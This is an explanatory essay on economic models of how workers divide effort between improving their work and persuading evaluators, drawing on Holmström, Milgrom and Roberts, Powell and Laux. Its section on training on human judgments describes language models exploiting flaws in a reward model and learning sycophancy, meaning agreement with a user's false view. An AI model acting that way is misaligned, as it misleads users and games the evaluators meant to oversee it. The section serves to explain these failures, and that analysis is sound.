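# How effort spent persuading evaluators responds to verifiability, evaluator precision and incentive strength

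## Persuasion effort and the three conditions that change it

People whose work someone else judges can get a better evaluation either by improving the work or by persuading the judge to think better of it. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1980s, mostly for employees who want bonuses, budgets or promotions from a superior. The question now also arises for language models, because developers train them on human judgments of their answers.

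An analyst at a retail company is writing a report on whether the company should open shops in a neighbouring country, and her manager's grade for the report will set her bonus. He can look up rents and wages and compare past sales with the accounts, but he cannot check the five-year sales forecast before the bonus is due. With one evening left, the analyst can either test the forecast against what happened when rival chains entered the same market, or make it look better tested than it is by picking a flattering comparison, moving the pessimistic scenario to an appendix and opening with the conclusion she knows her manager likes.

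Testing the forecast is *productive effort*, which improves the work being judged. Making it look better is *persuasion effort*, which changes the evaluator's judgment without changing the work. The *evaluator* is whoever or whatever scores the work, here the manager. The analyst's situation is common. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) lists software, films and academic papers among the products whose quality nobody can observe, or can observe only long after the worker has to be paid. Lang (2023) notes that companies rely on supervisors' subjective ratings because verifiable measures are often missing.

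Persuasion can be hard to distinguish from effort that improves a report, even when every sentence in the report is true. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, counts it as influence when a manager looks for extra facts that favour his view, leaves out points that do not, or tells a story that fits the facts but leans heavily in its conclusion. A clear explanation is even harder to classify because it both informs and persuades the reader. One workable test is whether the manager would make a better decision about the shops with the report as it stood after the evening's work than with the earlier version. A chart that shows clearly how far the forecast depends on rents passes this test, even though it probably raises the grade as well, whereas a chart with a cropped axis only raises the grade. Plenty of real work does some of each, and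 an hour spent on a clear summary may include twenty minutes of persuasion. Economic models mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming two separate efforts, each with its own effect on the grade.

### Hidden action and the marginal condition

If the manager could watch the analyst work, he could pay for hours of testing and pay nothing for hours of polish. When he cannot, economists call the situation *hidden action*. An agent (the analyst) acts on behalf of a principal (the company), which sees the result but not the action behind it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, the same problem arises when the principal sees the action but cannot describe it in advance or prove it to a court. For example, the manager may notice that a paragraph oversells, but a contract clause against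 overselling would still be hard to enforce.

*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), a plain-language companion piece from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, attributes the problem to a conflict of interest combined with imperfect measurement, so poor observation alone does no harm. An analyst who cared only about the shops would need no bonus and would have no reason to crop the axis.

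So the company ties pay to the grade, and the analyst decides how hard to work for it. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his lecture on receiving the prize, gives the standard account of that decision. Pay consists of a salary plus an amount b for each unit of measured performance (he writes α for the slope). If effort e costs the agent c(e), she raises it until

c′(e) = b,

where c′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort. Short of that point another hour earns more than it costs her; beyond it, less. The condition has a solution because the cost of an extra hour climbs. Powell gives a reason for the climb in the case of persuasion: time spent on influence crowds out the least useful tasks first and the important ones later.

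Suppose the company pays the analyst €8 per grade point. An hour of testing raises the grade by one point on average, and an hour of persuasion raises it by two, because the manager is easily impressed by the part he cannot check. The manager's *susceptibility*, γ, is the number of points gained per hour of persuasion, here 2. Suppose also that another hour of either activity costs the analyst €2 times the hours she has already spent on it. If e and m are her hours of testing and persuasion, she stops testing at 4 hours, where 8 = 2e, and stops persuading at 8 hours, where 2 × 8 = 2m. Treating the two costs separately keeps the arithmetic simple, but in practice both activities take time from the same evening, which matters a good deal in the multitask model.

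*Comparative statics* means changing one condition in such a model, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the new solution with the old one. If the bonus rises to €12 per point, the analyst spends 6 hours testing and 12 persuading. If the bonus stays at €8 but γ falls to 1, persuasion drops from 8 hours to 4 while testing stays at 4. The method compares only the two solutions, so it doesn't show how long the analyst takes to adjust or whether she overshoots along the way.

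### Verifiability, precision and incentive strength

This literature explains changes in persuasion effort mainly through three conditions. *Verifiability* is how far a hard signal can establish true quality. A *hard signal* is information that persuasion effort cannot change, such as an entry in the accounts or a test result, while a *swayable signal* is information that it can change, such as the confident tone of the forecast. Greater verifiability can lower γ in the analyst's problem, because slant counts for less in a report that the manager can mostly check. It can also give the company a second measure on which to base pay, at rate v, in addition to the swayable grade, which is paid at rate b.

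An evaluator who can check a claim may not do so. In the lobbying model of Rasmusen (1993), a politician may check a lobbyist's claim before deciding, and if he does, the effort spent on a false claim is wasted. But checking is a burden he would rather avoid, so some bluffing succeeds. A manager who has full access to the accounts but no time to review them is in much the same position.

*Evaluator precision* is the accuracy of the evaluator's own information about true quality. A manager who has opened shops in that country before already has a fair idea of what sales will be when he reads the forecast. Economists measure precision, h, as one divided by the variance of the error, so halving the typical error multiplies h by four. Precision differs from verifiability because the manager's experience doesn't prove anything to anyone else, and a well-written paragraph may still persuade him.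 Authors also apply the term to different things. Holmström places the noise in the measure that determines pay, while Powell places it in a public signal that the managers themselves can manipulate. A claim that better-informed evaluators attract less persuasion is therefore unclear unless it specifies which information has improved.

*Incentive strength* is how much the agent's reward changes per unit of measured performance (b or v in the notation above). The reward can be a promotion as well as a bonus. Holmström points out that employees work to impress the superiors who control promotion, and that these career incentives are likely to be stronger inside firms than in markets because employees usually know whom they have to impress. An analyst on a flat salary may therefore have a strong incentive.

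### Fixed and redesigned rewards

In the example so far, the company kept paying €8 per point however much the manager could check. A company that noticed a rise in verifiability would probably revise the bonus, and that revision can reverse the effect on persuasion effort. Under a *fixed scheme*, rewards stay the same and only the agent responds to the rise. Under a *redesigned scheme*, the principal first sets new rewards to suit the new conditions, and the agent then responds to both changes.

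Suppose an hour of testing is worth €40 to the company and an hour of persuasion is worth nothing. At a bonus of b per point, the analyst tests for b/2 hours and persuades for γb/2. Her cost is the sum of the squares of these two numbers, so the surplus (the company's gain less her cost) is 20b − (1 + γ²)b²/4. The surplus is largest when b = 40/(1 + γ²). With γ = 2, that is €8, the bonus at the start of the example. Now suppose the manager gains access to data that halves γ.

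| Situation | γ | Bonus per point | Hours of testing | Hours of persuasion | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | €8 | 4 | 8 | €80 |
| Better checking, old bonus | 1 | €8 | 4 | 4 | €128 |
| Better checking, new bonus | 1 | €20 | 10 | 10 | €200 |
| Better checking still, new bonus again | 0.5 | €32 | 16 | 8 | €320 |

Better checking halves persuasion under the old bonus, but under the new one persuasion rises from 8 hours to 10. The company raises the bonus because the grade is harder to sway, and the higher bonus encourages more persuasion as well as more work. Persuasion does not always rise when checking improves. When γ falls further, to 0.5, persuasion drops again even though the company has raised the bonus once more. Hours of persuasion are a poor measure of how well a reward scheme works, since the company's problem eases at every step, including the one where persuasion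 rises.

Evaluator precision divides the two answers differently. Suppose the grade contains random error, and the analyst dislikes risk. With pay on a straight line and the slope fixed, the error makes her income less certain but does not appear in c′(e) = b, so a more accurate grade leaves her effort exactly where it was. A principal who can redesign the pay has to weigh effort against the risk he loads onto her. For a single productive task, with output valued at one per unit, Holmström derives the best slope as

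b* = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the error and c″ is the rate at which the cost of an extra hour climbs. With r and c″ both equal to 1, cutting the variance from 1 to one third lifts the best slope from 1/2 to 3/4, and effort rises by half. The response to precision is nil under fixed pay and positive under redesigned pay, and the same agent with the same tastes produces both.

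The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that most contracts researchers observe are ones that firms and workers chose to suit their circumstances. Comparing firms with strong and weak incentives therefore also compares different people in different jobs. A change of pay that comes from outside is more informative, but it still needs careful interpretation. The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent after new management at an auto glass company replaced fixed pay with piece rates. About half of the gain came from the average worker responding to the incentive, and the rest came from more productive people choosing to work there.

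### Training on human judgments

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers usually turn such a model into an assistant. They first tune it on good answers that people have written. Human raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single score. In the most common version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, this chance is about 73 per cent. Finally, developers adjust the language model, now called the *policy*, to produce answers with high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a policy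 trained on the score alone may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving its answers. *Training pressure* is how hard this last step pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers and away from the starting model.

The raters don't give reasons for their choices. Liu and colleagues print a pair of answers to the question of who the president of South Africa is. One gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa in full sentences and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the longer answer, perhaps for its accuracy, perhaps for its manner. A reward model fitted to many such choices will assign higher reward to whatever features preferred answers tend to share. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement will earn reward too, and training will make it more common. *Sycophancy* is agreement with a user's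 stated or implied view when that view is false, such as saying yes to a user who writes that she is fairly sure Zuma is still president. It resembles the analyst's habit of opening with the conclusion her manager likes, except that a language model doesn't give up its free time or earn a bonus.

### Three families of models

Three families of economic models bear on the analyst's choice. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) and a chapter by Milgrom and Roberts in *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (edited by Alt and Shepsle, 1990) study employees who spend working time trying to sway a superior with discretion over decisions that affect them. In Holmström and Milgrom's (1991) multitask model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. In Prendergast's (1993) model, which Holmström cites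 in connection with pandering, a supervisor assesses a subordinate's report by comparing it with what the supervisor already thinks.

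## How much effort goes into swaying a decision maker who has discretion

The influence-cost models apply to a later stage of the analyst's career. Suppose the retail company does open shops in the neighbouring country and needs someone to run them. The manager will choose between the analyst and a colleague, who both want the post. Over the next few months, the analyst can spend all her time on her ordinary work or use some of it to look like the right person for the job, perhaps by getting a certificate in international retail and attending meetings where the manager will notice her.

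### The stake, the information and the discretion

Milgrom attributes the problem to employment contracts. When changing jobs is costly, contracts usually don't compensate workers for events and decisions after hiring. If the company fully compensated the losing candidate for missing the post, or if she could easily get an equally good one elsewhere, neither candidate would care much whom the manager chose. Otherwise, one candidate will end up much better off than the other, so both have a reason to spend some effort swaying the manager.

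A stake does harm mainly when the manager can't find out what he needs by himself. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, assume that he can't, because the people who hold the relevant information are the ones with a personal interest in the decision. The analyst knows the new market best because she wrote the report on it, which is also why she is a candidate. Milgrom and Roberts's chapter in Alt and Shepsle gives the much larger example of the United States Congress, which relies on the armed forces for information about military spending. Congress knows that the services have reasons to slant that information, but it cannot separate rivalry between them, or personal ambition, from real concern about national security.

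The decision must also be open to influence. A court that orders a polluting plant to close has to justify the order by a rule. A company's head office can close the plant for its own reasons, replace the plant manager instead, or change its mind after an informal conversation. In the 1990 chapter, Milgrom and Roberts therefore expect more influence activity wherever authority becomes more centralized and less bound by rules, in government as much as in business. They give the example of American tort litigation, where novel legal arguments had begun to win more often. The courts were acting more like discretionary authorities, and litigants were spending heavily to persuade them.

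Milgrom and Roberts's main business case is the conglomerate Tenneco, which bought the Houston Oil and Minerals Corporation in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year the subsidiary had lost 34 per cent of its management, 25 per cent of its exploration staff and 19 per cent of its production staff. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, but a Tenneco executive said the group had to apply one standard of pay to everybody. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that employees elsewhere in the group may have wanted Houston's pay, which made an exception for Houston hard to maintain. They also acknowledge that Tenneco's executives may simply have thought the pay too generous and misjudged the effect of cutting it. The case is consistent with their theory but gives little reason to prefer it to the explanation that the executives made a mistake.

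### Why the manager cannot just ignore it

The manager could announce that he will ignore lobbying. Milgrom and Roberts think organisations should do this wherever they can, but the announcement is often hard to believe. Suppose he promises the post to whichever candidate gets more done this year. Once the year is over, his decision can't change how much work was done, so he will want to choose the person whose training and credentials best qualify them to run shops abroad. Both candidates expect this, so they spend time polishing their credentials and less time on this year's work. Game theorists say that such a promise is not *subgame perfect*, meaning that the person who made it would rather break it when the time comes.

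Employees can influence a decision without lobbying anyone. Milgrom and Roberts give the examples of managers who avoid risky but profitable investments because a failure would look bad, and employees who waste time working out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them. Their *influence costs* cover these lost hours, the worse decisions that follow from distorted information, and whatever the organisation gives up to prevent either. A company that never consults its staff may therefore have no lobbying and still bear large influence costs.

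### Access, criteria and pay

Milgrom and Roberts's 1988 essay describes three remedies. The organisation can limit access to the decision maker, for example by having the manager decide the appointment from the files, without interviews. It can change the criteria to favour people who do well at productive work, for example by giving more weight to the accuracy of the analyst's past forecasts and less to her certificate. Or it can pay directly for productive work.

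They conclude that an efficiently designed organisation uses pay only as a last resort, after it has altered access and criteria. What each remedy acts on makes this ranking plausible. Limiting access reduces what an hour of persuasion can earn. So does a change of criteria, which also turns the post itself into a reward for good work, and the company has to give the post to somebody anyway. A slight tilt in the criteria costs little, since it alters the choice only when the candidates are nearly level. A bonus for output, by contrast, leaves the return to persuasion where it was and has to outbid it. It also exposes the analyst to luck in measured output, for which she will want a higher salary. (How performance pay divides her effort is the subject of the multitask model.)

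Pay can instead be set to reduce what employees stand to gain from a decision. If the person who runs the shops earns only slightly more than the person who stays behind, neither has much reason to lobby. Milgrom and Roberts interpreted the employment practices of large Japanese firms of the time this way. Lifetime employment, small wage differences within an age group and promotion mostly by seniority left employees with little to gain from any one decision, so the firms could involve them widely in decision making without inviting much lobbying.

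Each remedy has drawbacks. Filling a post by seniority sometimes means choosing the weaker candidate, and a manager who works only from the files misses what he would have learned in an interview. When pay differences are small, some valued employees leave for more money. Milgrom concludes that organisations should limit discretion above all where a decision has large effects on who gets what but otherwise matters little to the organisation. Holiday rotas and the allocation of offices therefore suit a fixed rule. The post abroad is a harder case, because the company also needs the right person in it.

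### How much weight the manager gives to her

The verbal argument leaves open how persuasion responds when the manager becomes better informed, but we can use a small model to work this out. The model simplifies Powell's by having the analyst gain the same amount from each additional point in the manager's estimate of her. It also adds a hard signal.

Let q be how well the analyst would really run the shops. Before the contest the manager already has some expectation of q, his *prior*, with precision h_0. He then forms an impression of her,

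x = q + m + noise,

where m is her persuasion effort and the noise has precision h_x. He may also see a hard signal,

y = q + noise,

such as the audited results of a shop she once ran. The noise in y is separate, with precision h_y. If all the uncertain quantities follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and are independent, his best estimate of q is a weighted average in which each piece of information counts in proportion to its precision. The weight on his impression is

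w = h_x / (h_0 + h_x + h_y).

An extra unit of persuasion raises x by one, and so raises his estimate by w. If each point in the estimate is worth S to the analyst, the extra unit earns her S·w. Suppose m units of persuasion cost her k·m²/2, so that one more costs k·m, where k reflects how quickly the work she neglects becomes more important. She stops where the two are equal:

m = S·w/k.

Since a post is all or nothing, S is the value of the post multiplied by the rise in her chance of getting it when the manager's estimate goes up by a point. If the post is worth 10 to her and her chance rises by 10 percentage points, S is 1. S is lower when the manager has less discretion, because her chance then rises by less. If a seniority rule settles half of all such appointments before he has any say, the same point adds only 5 percentage points, S falls to 0.5, and persuasion halves.

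The table shows how persuasion changes as the manager's information improves, with S, k, h_0 and h_x all equal to 1. The last column is the variance of his estimation error when he correctly allows for her persuasion.

| The manager's information | h_x | h_y | w | Persuasion, m | Cost of persuasion | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and impression | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
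| Hard signal added | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| Sharper impression, no hard signal | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.25 |
| Sharper impression and hard signal | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.17 |

The hard signal and the sharper impression improve the manager's accuracy by the same amount, but the analyst spends three times as much effort on persuasion when the improvement comes through the impression, and her effort cost is nine times as high. When the impression becomes more accurate, for example because the manager has become a better interviewer, he relies on it more, so she puts more effort into swaying it. A better hard signal reduces her effort because he then relies on the impression less. The common claim that people waste less time flattering a well-informed boss is therefore true only for some kinds of information. Prior knowledge of the analyst, such as a manager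 gains by working with her for years, has the same effect as the hard signal. Raising h_0 from 1 to 3, with no hard signal, also reduces persuasion to 0.25.

This comparison holds her ability to sway the impression fixed. If each unit of persuasion moves x by γ instead of by one, the solution becomes m = γ·S·w/k. If the manager interviews better, γ may well fall too. For instance, a structured interview with set questions probably tells him more about the candidates and gives them less room to charm him. In the third row of the table, persuasion stays above its starting level of 0.5 unless γ falls below two thirds.

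### Discounting

The manager can correct for her persuasion. He knows what the post is worth to her and roughly how hard she finds persuasion, so he can work out that m is 0.5 and subtract it from x, which makes his estimate right on average. The idea is older than these models. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, points to Richard Cyert and James March, who wrote in 1963 that anyone who introduces bias in communication into a theory must also introduce "interpretive adjustment" by the listener. Gibbons regards the passage as a forerunner of Milgrom and Roberts's work on influence.

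The analyst keeps trying to persuade the manager even though he discounts for it. If she stopped while he went on subtracting 0.5, his estimate of her would fall by w × 0.5 = 0.25, lowering her payoff by 0.25, and she would save only 0.125 in effort. His estimate ends up the same as if she had made no effort to persuade him and he had subtracted nothing, so her effort is wasted even though it misleads nobody.

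A naive manager, who takes x at face value, attracts exactly as much persuasion as one who discounts it. She gains S·w from one more unit whatever he subtracts, because w depends on how precise his information is. But his judgment is now too high by w·m, which is 0.25 at the start of the example and 0.56 with the sharper impression. His average squared error, which is the error variance plus the square of this bias, is 0.5625 with the original impression and 0.566 with the sharper one. Tripling the precision of what he sees therefore leaves him very slightly worse off, because the added bias from persuasion outweighs the drop in error variance. The hard signal cuts his average squared error to 0.254. It seems unlikely that many managers are this naive, though some of the evaluators in model training do no discounting at all.

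Even a naive manager would rank two candidates correctly if both persuaded equally hard, since he would overrate both by the same amount. He can get the ranking wrong when they differ in ways he can't see. Suppose persuasion is half as burdensome for the colleague, so that k is 0.5 for him and he chooses m = 1. A manager who knows that one of the two persuades more easily, but not which one, might subtract the average, 0.75, from both. At a weight of one half, he then overrates the colleague by 0.125 and underrates the analyst by the same amount. He should also give the impression somewhat less weight, since differences in persuasiveness add noise, but he can't remove the error. Milgrom and Roberts write that decision makers sometimes cannot unscramble what they hear and have to act on information they know to be inaccurate. Powell rules this out by assumption, so the only loss from influence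 in his model is the effort itself. That makes the mathematics tractable, but it leaves out what is probably the larger part of the loss in the Congress example.

### Career concerns

The same reasoning appears in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999), where the effort is productive. A manager's employers pay her in advance and cannot tie her pay to results. Her output is the sum of her talent, her effort and noise. Neither she nor her employers know her talent, and they infer it from her past output, so she has a reason to work hard this year, to seem more talented and earn more next year. In equilibrium, the employers correctly anticipate her effort and subtract it from her output when they judge her talent, so she doesn't fool them. She keeps up the effort because, if she eased off, they would mistake the lower output for a lack of talent.

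As her record grows, each new result counts for less. If the prior and a year's output are equally precise, the market gives her first year's result a weight of one half, her second one third and her third one quarter, and her effort declines towards zero. An employee's effort to persuade a boss should fade in the same way the longer they work together. Holmström cites a study by Medoff and Abraham in which younger employees appeared more productive, though he says the evidence is not overwhelmingly strong.

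Effort can persist if talent changes from year to year, because employers always have something left to learn. Suppose the yearly drift in talent is as large as the noise in output, and the manager values next year's pay at nine tenths of this year's. By Holmström's formula, her long-run return to a unit of effort is about 85 per cent of what that unit produces, so she works somewhat less than would be efficient. She comes closer to the efficient level when employers observe output more accurately. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of Holmström's paper and found that the results still hold qualitatively.

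Greater precision therefore increases effort in both models, and whether that is good depends on what the effort produces. A more precise view of output makes Holmström's manager work harder, while a more precise impression of the analyst makes her spend more time at meetings where she isn't needed. Holmström himself contrasts productive effort with the entirely wasted effort of students who, out of concern for their reputation, work for grades in a subject they will never use.

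### Closed doors and divided control

Powell turns to what organisations might do about influence that discounting fails to deter. Two managers disagree about two decisions, and whoever controls a decision relies on a public signal that the other can manipulate. Each manager's influence effort equals

(decisions he does not control) × (how much he cares) × (how far they disagree) × (weight on the signal).

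The first three terms together serve as S. Disagreement matters as much as the stakes, because a manager who wants the same decision as his colleague has no reason to mislead him.

This affects who should be in charge, because concentrating control in one manager can raise the cost of influence even when total effort stays the same. Suppose the last three terms multiply to 1 and the cost of effort is half its square. If two managers each control one decision, both spend 1 on influence, at a total cost of 1. If one manager controls both decisions, the other spends 2, at a cost of 2. The cost doubles because the powerless manager now neglects important work as well as trivial work. Powell recalls that after IBM took power away from its personal-computer division in 1984, the division's head regularly spent several days a week at company headquarters on internal politics and approvals.

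Control by one person can still be worthwhile if that person cares more about the decisions. In Powell's model, divided control is better when

w² ≥ (α_L − α_R) / (3α_R² − α_L²),

where α_L and α_R measure how much the two managers care, and α_L is larger than α_R but less than √3 times as large. With values of 1.2 and 1, control should be divided once the weight on the signal exceeds about 0.36. The more informative a swayable signal is, the stronger the case for splitting up authority over the decisions that depend on it.

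The other instrument is for the manager to refuse to hear from the candidates, which removes any reason to influence him and leaves him to decide on his prior. In the analyst example, suppose each unit of error variance in the manager's estimate costs the company L. With no hard signal and h_x = 1, listening to her cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5, which is worth 0.5·L, but leads to persuasion that costs 0.125. Refusing to listen is therefore better for the company if L is below 0.25. If the stake S doubles, the cost of persuasion rises fourfold, to 0.5, and refusing is better for any L below 1. This agrees with Milgrom's advice to restrict discretion where a decision matters a great deal to the employees and little to the organisation.

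The precision result can also reverse if the company can close the door. When L = 0.3, the company at first lets the manager listen. If his impression becomes three times as precise and the policy stays the same, persuasion rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But the company now gains 0.225 from listening and loses 0.281 from the persuasion that listening encourages, so if it could redesign its policy it would close the door, and persuasion would fall to zero. It would also close the door after gaining the hard signal, because the impression would then add little to what the manager already knows. Similarly, Powell finds that closed doors suit firms where the decision maker is already well informed and would otherwise rely heavily on a signal that others can sway.

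A manager who refuses to listen to employees in order to discourage lobbying will find it hard to keep refusing. Once everyone has stopped lobbying, the manager would like to hear what they know just before deciding, and employees who expect this will prepare for it. Powell lists ways executives commit themselves to not listening, which are to overfill their diaries, work in another building, decide before the useful information arrives, or leave the decision to someone who follows the rules strictly.

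Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) treated the boundary of the firm as another such commitment. As Powell describes their model, a company that sells a division commits itself to decisions that cannot depend on what the division knows. Milgrom and Roberts had already suggested that this partly explains why companies spin off unprofitable subsidiaries, whose staff would otherwise keep pressing the parent to cover their losses. They apply the same reasoning to universities that make each school live on its own revenue. A faculty can still complain that the law school is better paid, but it has less to gain from complaining when money cannot easily move between schools.

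In Powell's model, putting one person in charge of everything strengthens the case for rigid rules, though some firms still do best with a single decision maker who is open to persuasion. Gibbons considers this an important change of view. Earlier writers had treated bureaucracy as an unexplained drawback of bringing activities into one firm, whereas in Powell's model firms choose it because concentrated authority encourages so many attempts to influence decisions.

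Evidence for this view is harder to find. Powell cites surveys in which Bloom and Van Reenen scored manufacturing plants on eighteen management practices and found that plants with higher scores performed better. Influence costs could produce that pattern through selection, because firms with more internal disagreement would perform worse and would also have more reason to adopt closed-door practices. An outsider who forced those firms to open up would make them perform even worse. Powell concedes that this argument assumes firms choose their practices well. If some firms don't know about better practices, outside advice would help. The correlation between scores and performance is consistent with both explanations.

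### When costly influence is useful

Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, argues that a company may want to require influence activities, which most of this literature treats as waste. A division manager can propose a project that will enlarge his division. He benefits whenever headquarters approves it, and benefits more if the project is good, but finding out whether it is good takes effort. Headquarters announces that it will approve the project only if he first does a fixed amount of work to win approval, such as attending a long round of meetings and preparing detailed financial analyses. A manager who has investigated the project will do this work only if the project is worth it to him, so his willingness to do it gives headquarters some information about the project's quality.

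The hurdle also gives the manager a reason to investigate. Suppose his personal benefit from a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so the average is 5. If the hurdle is 2, he would push for every project even without investigating, and knowing the quality in advance is worth only 0.2 to him on average. If the hurdle is 8, he would give up on any project he hadn't investigated, and the knowledge is again worth 0.2. At a hurdle of 5 it is worth 1.25. Laux shows that the incentive to investigate is always greatest when the hurdle equals the average benefit. If that hurdle doesn't separate profitable projects from unprofitable ones, headquarters has to accept some bad approvals or some bad refusals in return for a better-informed manager.

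Bonuses alone could provide the same incentives, but Laux finds that adding the hurdle lets headquarters provide them more cheaply. Without a hurdle, headquarters must reward the manager for not proposing a project, or he would propose every project without investigating it. Suppose half of all projects are good, investigation costs the manager 1, and he gets no personal benefit from approval. Headquarters then has to pay him 4 for a good project and 2 for holding back, or 3 on average. A hurdle that costs him 2 to clear can replace the payment for holding back, which lowers his average wage to 2. Headquarters gains 1, but the two together are worse off by 1, because the manager gives up 1 in wages and also spends an average of 1 clearing the hurdle.

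The result depends on conditions that the analyst's case doesn't meet. Headquarters can see exactly how much effort the manager makes and can commit to the hurdle in advance. The manager's benefit, or his pay in the version with bonuses, has to rise with the project's true quality, since otherwise he would have as much reason to fight for a bad project as for a good one. His effort is a requirement for approval and doesn't make the project look any better than it is. The analyst's persuasion is hidden, and she wants the post whether or not she would be good at it.

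Powell mentions a looser way in which influence might do some good. People must be credible to persuade, so they may gather useful information. He shows that an employee who wants to exert more influence will gather more information only if doing one makes the other easier, as when both require her to learn the details of a complicated problem. In that case, there can be more than one equilibrium. If a manager expects an analyst to study the market thoroughly and argue her case hard, he will give her signal a lot of weight, which makes both worthwhile for her. If he expects little of either, he will give her signal little weight, and she will have no reason to do more.

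## How pay for measured performance divides effort between output and persuasion

Suppose the analyst gets the post and runs the shops abroad. She no longer has to compete for an appointment, but the company still has to decide how to pay her. It can tie her pay to audited sales or to her manager's grade for how well she runs the shops, or it can pay a flat salary. In the influence-cost models, the stake came from a decision that somebody had to make anyway, whereas in the multitask model the company sets the reward itself, and the terms it chooses affect how she divides her effort between tasks.

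### Pay on a straight line

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model an agent who works for a company and chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Her efforts, a list t, cost her C(t) and bring the company a benefit B(t), which the company may never observe. The company sees only a list of measures, x. In the simplest version, each measure equals the effort on one task plus a normally distributed error. The company pays her a salary plus a fixed amount for each unit of each measure, and α is the list of these rates.

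The agent is averse to risk, so she values an income with mean M and variance V the same as a certain income of M − rV/2, where r measures her risk aversion and rV/2 is the *risk premium*. If she earns a bonus of €8 per grade point and the error in the grade has a standard deviation of 5 points, her bonus has a standard deviation of €40 and a variance of 1,600. With r = 0.01, the risk premium is €8. Doubling the bonus rate would raise it to €32, because the variance grows with the square of the rate.

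This premium depends on the pay rates and not on her effort, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. She adds effort to each task until

α_i = C_i(t),

where C_i(t) is the cost of one more unit of effort on task i. It is the marginal condition from the start of the analyst's story, repeated for every task.

The company can't ignore the premium. It has to offer a package she will accept, so in the end it pays for both her effort and her risk. The best rates are those that maximise

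B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·αᵀΣα,

where Σ is a table of the variances of the errors and the covariances between them, and αᵀΣα is the variance of her pay. The salary has dropped out because it only moves money between the two sides. Replacing α by the marginal costs, C′, and setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives B′ − C′ − r·C″·Σ·C′ = 0. Since C′ equals α, this rearranges to

α = (I + r·C″·Σ)⁻¹·B′.

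B′, at the right of the formula, lists what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the company. If the agent didn't mind risk, r would be zero and the bracket would reduce to the identity matrix I, which leaves B′ unchanged, so the pay rate for each task would equal its full worth to the company. C″ is a table of how quickly the agent's cost of extra effort rises. Its diagonal entries show how much more an hour on a task costs her when she has already spent longer on that task, and the other entries show the increase when she has spent longer on a different one. The power of −1 is the matrix version of division, so more risk aversion or more noise generally lowers the rates. Steeper costs do too, because an agent whose costs rise steeply hardly responds to a higher rate, and the company would be exposing her to more risk for little extra work.

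When the tasks don't affect each other's cost and the errors are unrelated, the rule breaks up into separate rules:

α_i = B_i / (1 + r·C_ii·σ_i²).

With a single task worth one per unit, this is the slope Holmström derived in his prize lecture. The multitask model differs from the older theory only in the off-diagonal entries of C″, which measure how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on another.

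Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that pay that rises at a constant rate with measured performance is the best contract when the agent works continuously and watches her results build up. In that setting, a bonus for reaching a target would tempt her to ease off once the target was safe, whereas a constant rate gives her the same reason to work every day. They think the model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit that they use it beyond those periods because it is easy to work with.

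### A task that nobody can measure

Holmström and Milgrom's leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, but they largely miss curiosity and the ability to reason. Let teaching basic skills be task 1 and teaching reasoning be task 2. Having no measure of task 2 is the same as having one with infinite error, so the school pays nothing for it, and the best rate for task 1 becomes

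α_1 = (B_1 − B_2·C_12/C_22) / [1 + r·σ_1²·(C_11 − C_12²/C_22)].

The term subtracted in the numerator is the value lost when pay draws the teacher's effort away from reasoning. For each additional unit of effort she puts into basic skills, she puts C_12/C_22 fewer units into reasoning, each worth B_2.

Suppose B_1, B_2, C_11, C_22 and r·σ_1² all equal 1. If the tasks don't compete, so that C_12 is zero, the best rate for basic skills is 0.5. If C_12 is 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.29. If reasoning is also twice as valuable as basic skills, so that B_2 is 2, the best rate is zero, even though basic skills are worth teaching and the tests measure them. If reasoning is worth even more, the formula gives a negative rate, but a school that penalised good results would get bad ones, since teachers can lower scores without extra effort. If the tasks instead help each other, with C_12 at −0.5 and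 B_2 back at 1, the best rate is 0.86.

This argument assumes that the teacher puts some effort into teaching reasoning without being paid for it. Older models could ignore unpaid effort, but here the whole case for weak incentives depends on it, because paying a high rate for basic skills does no harm if the teacher would never have taught reasoning anyway.

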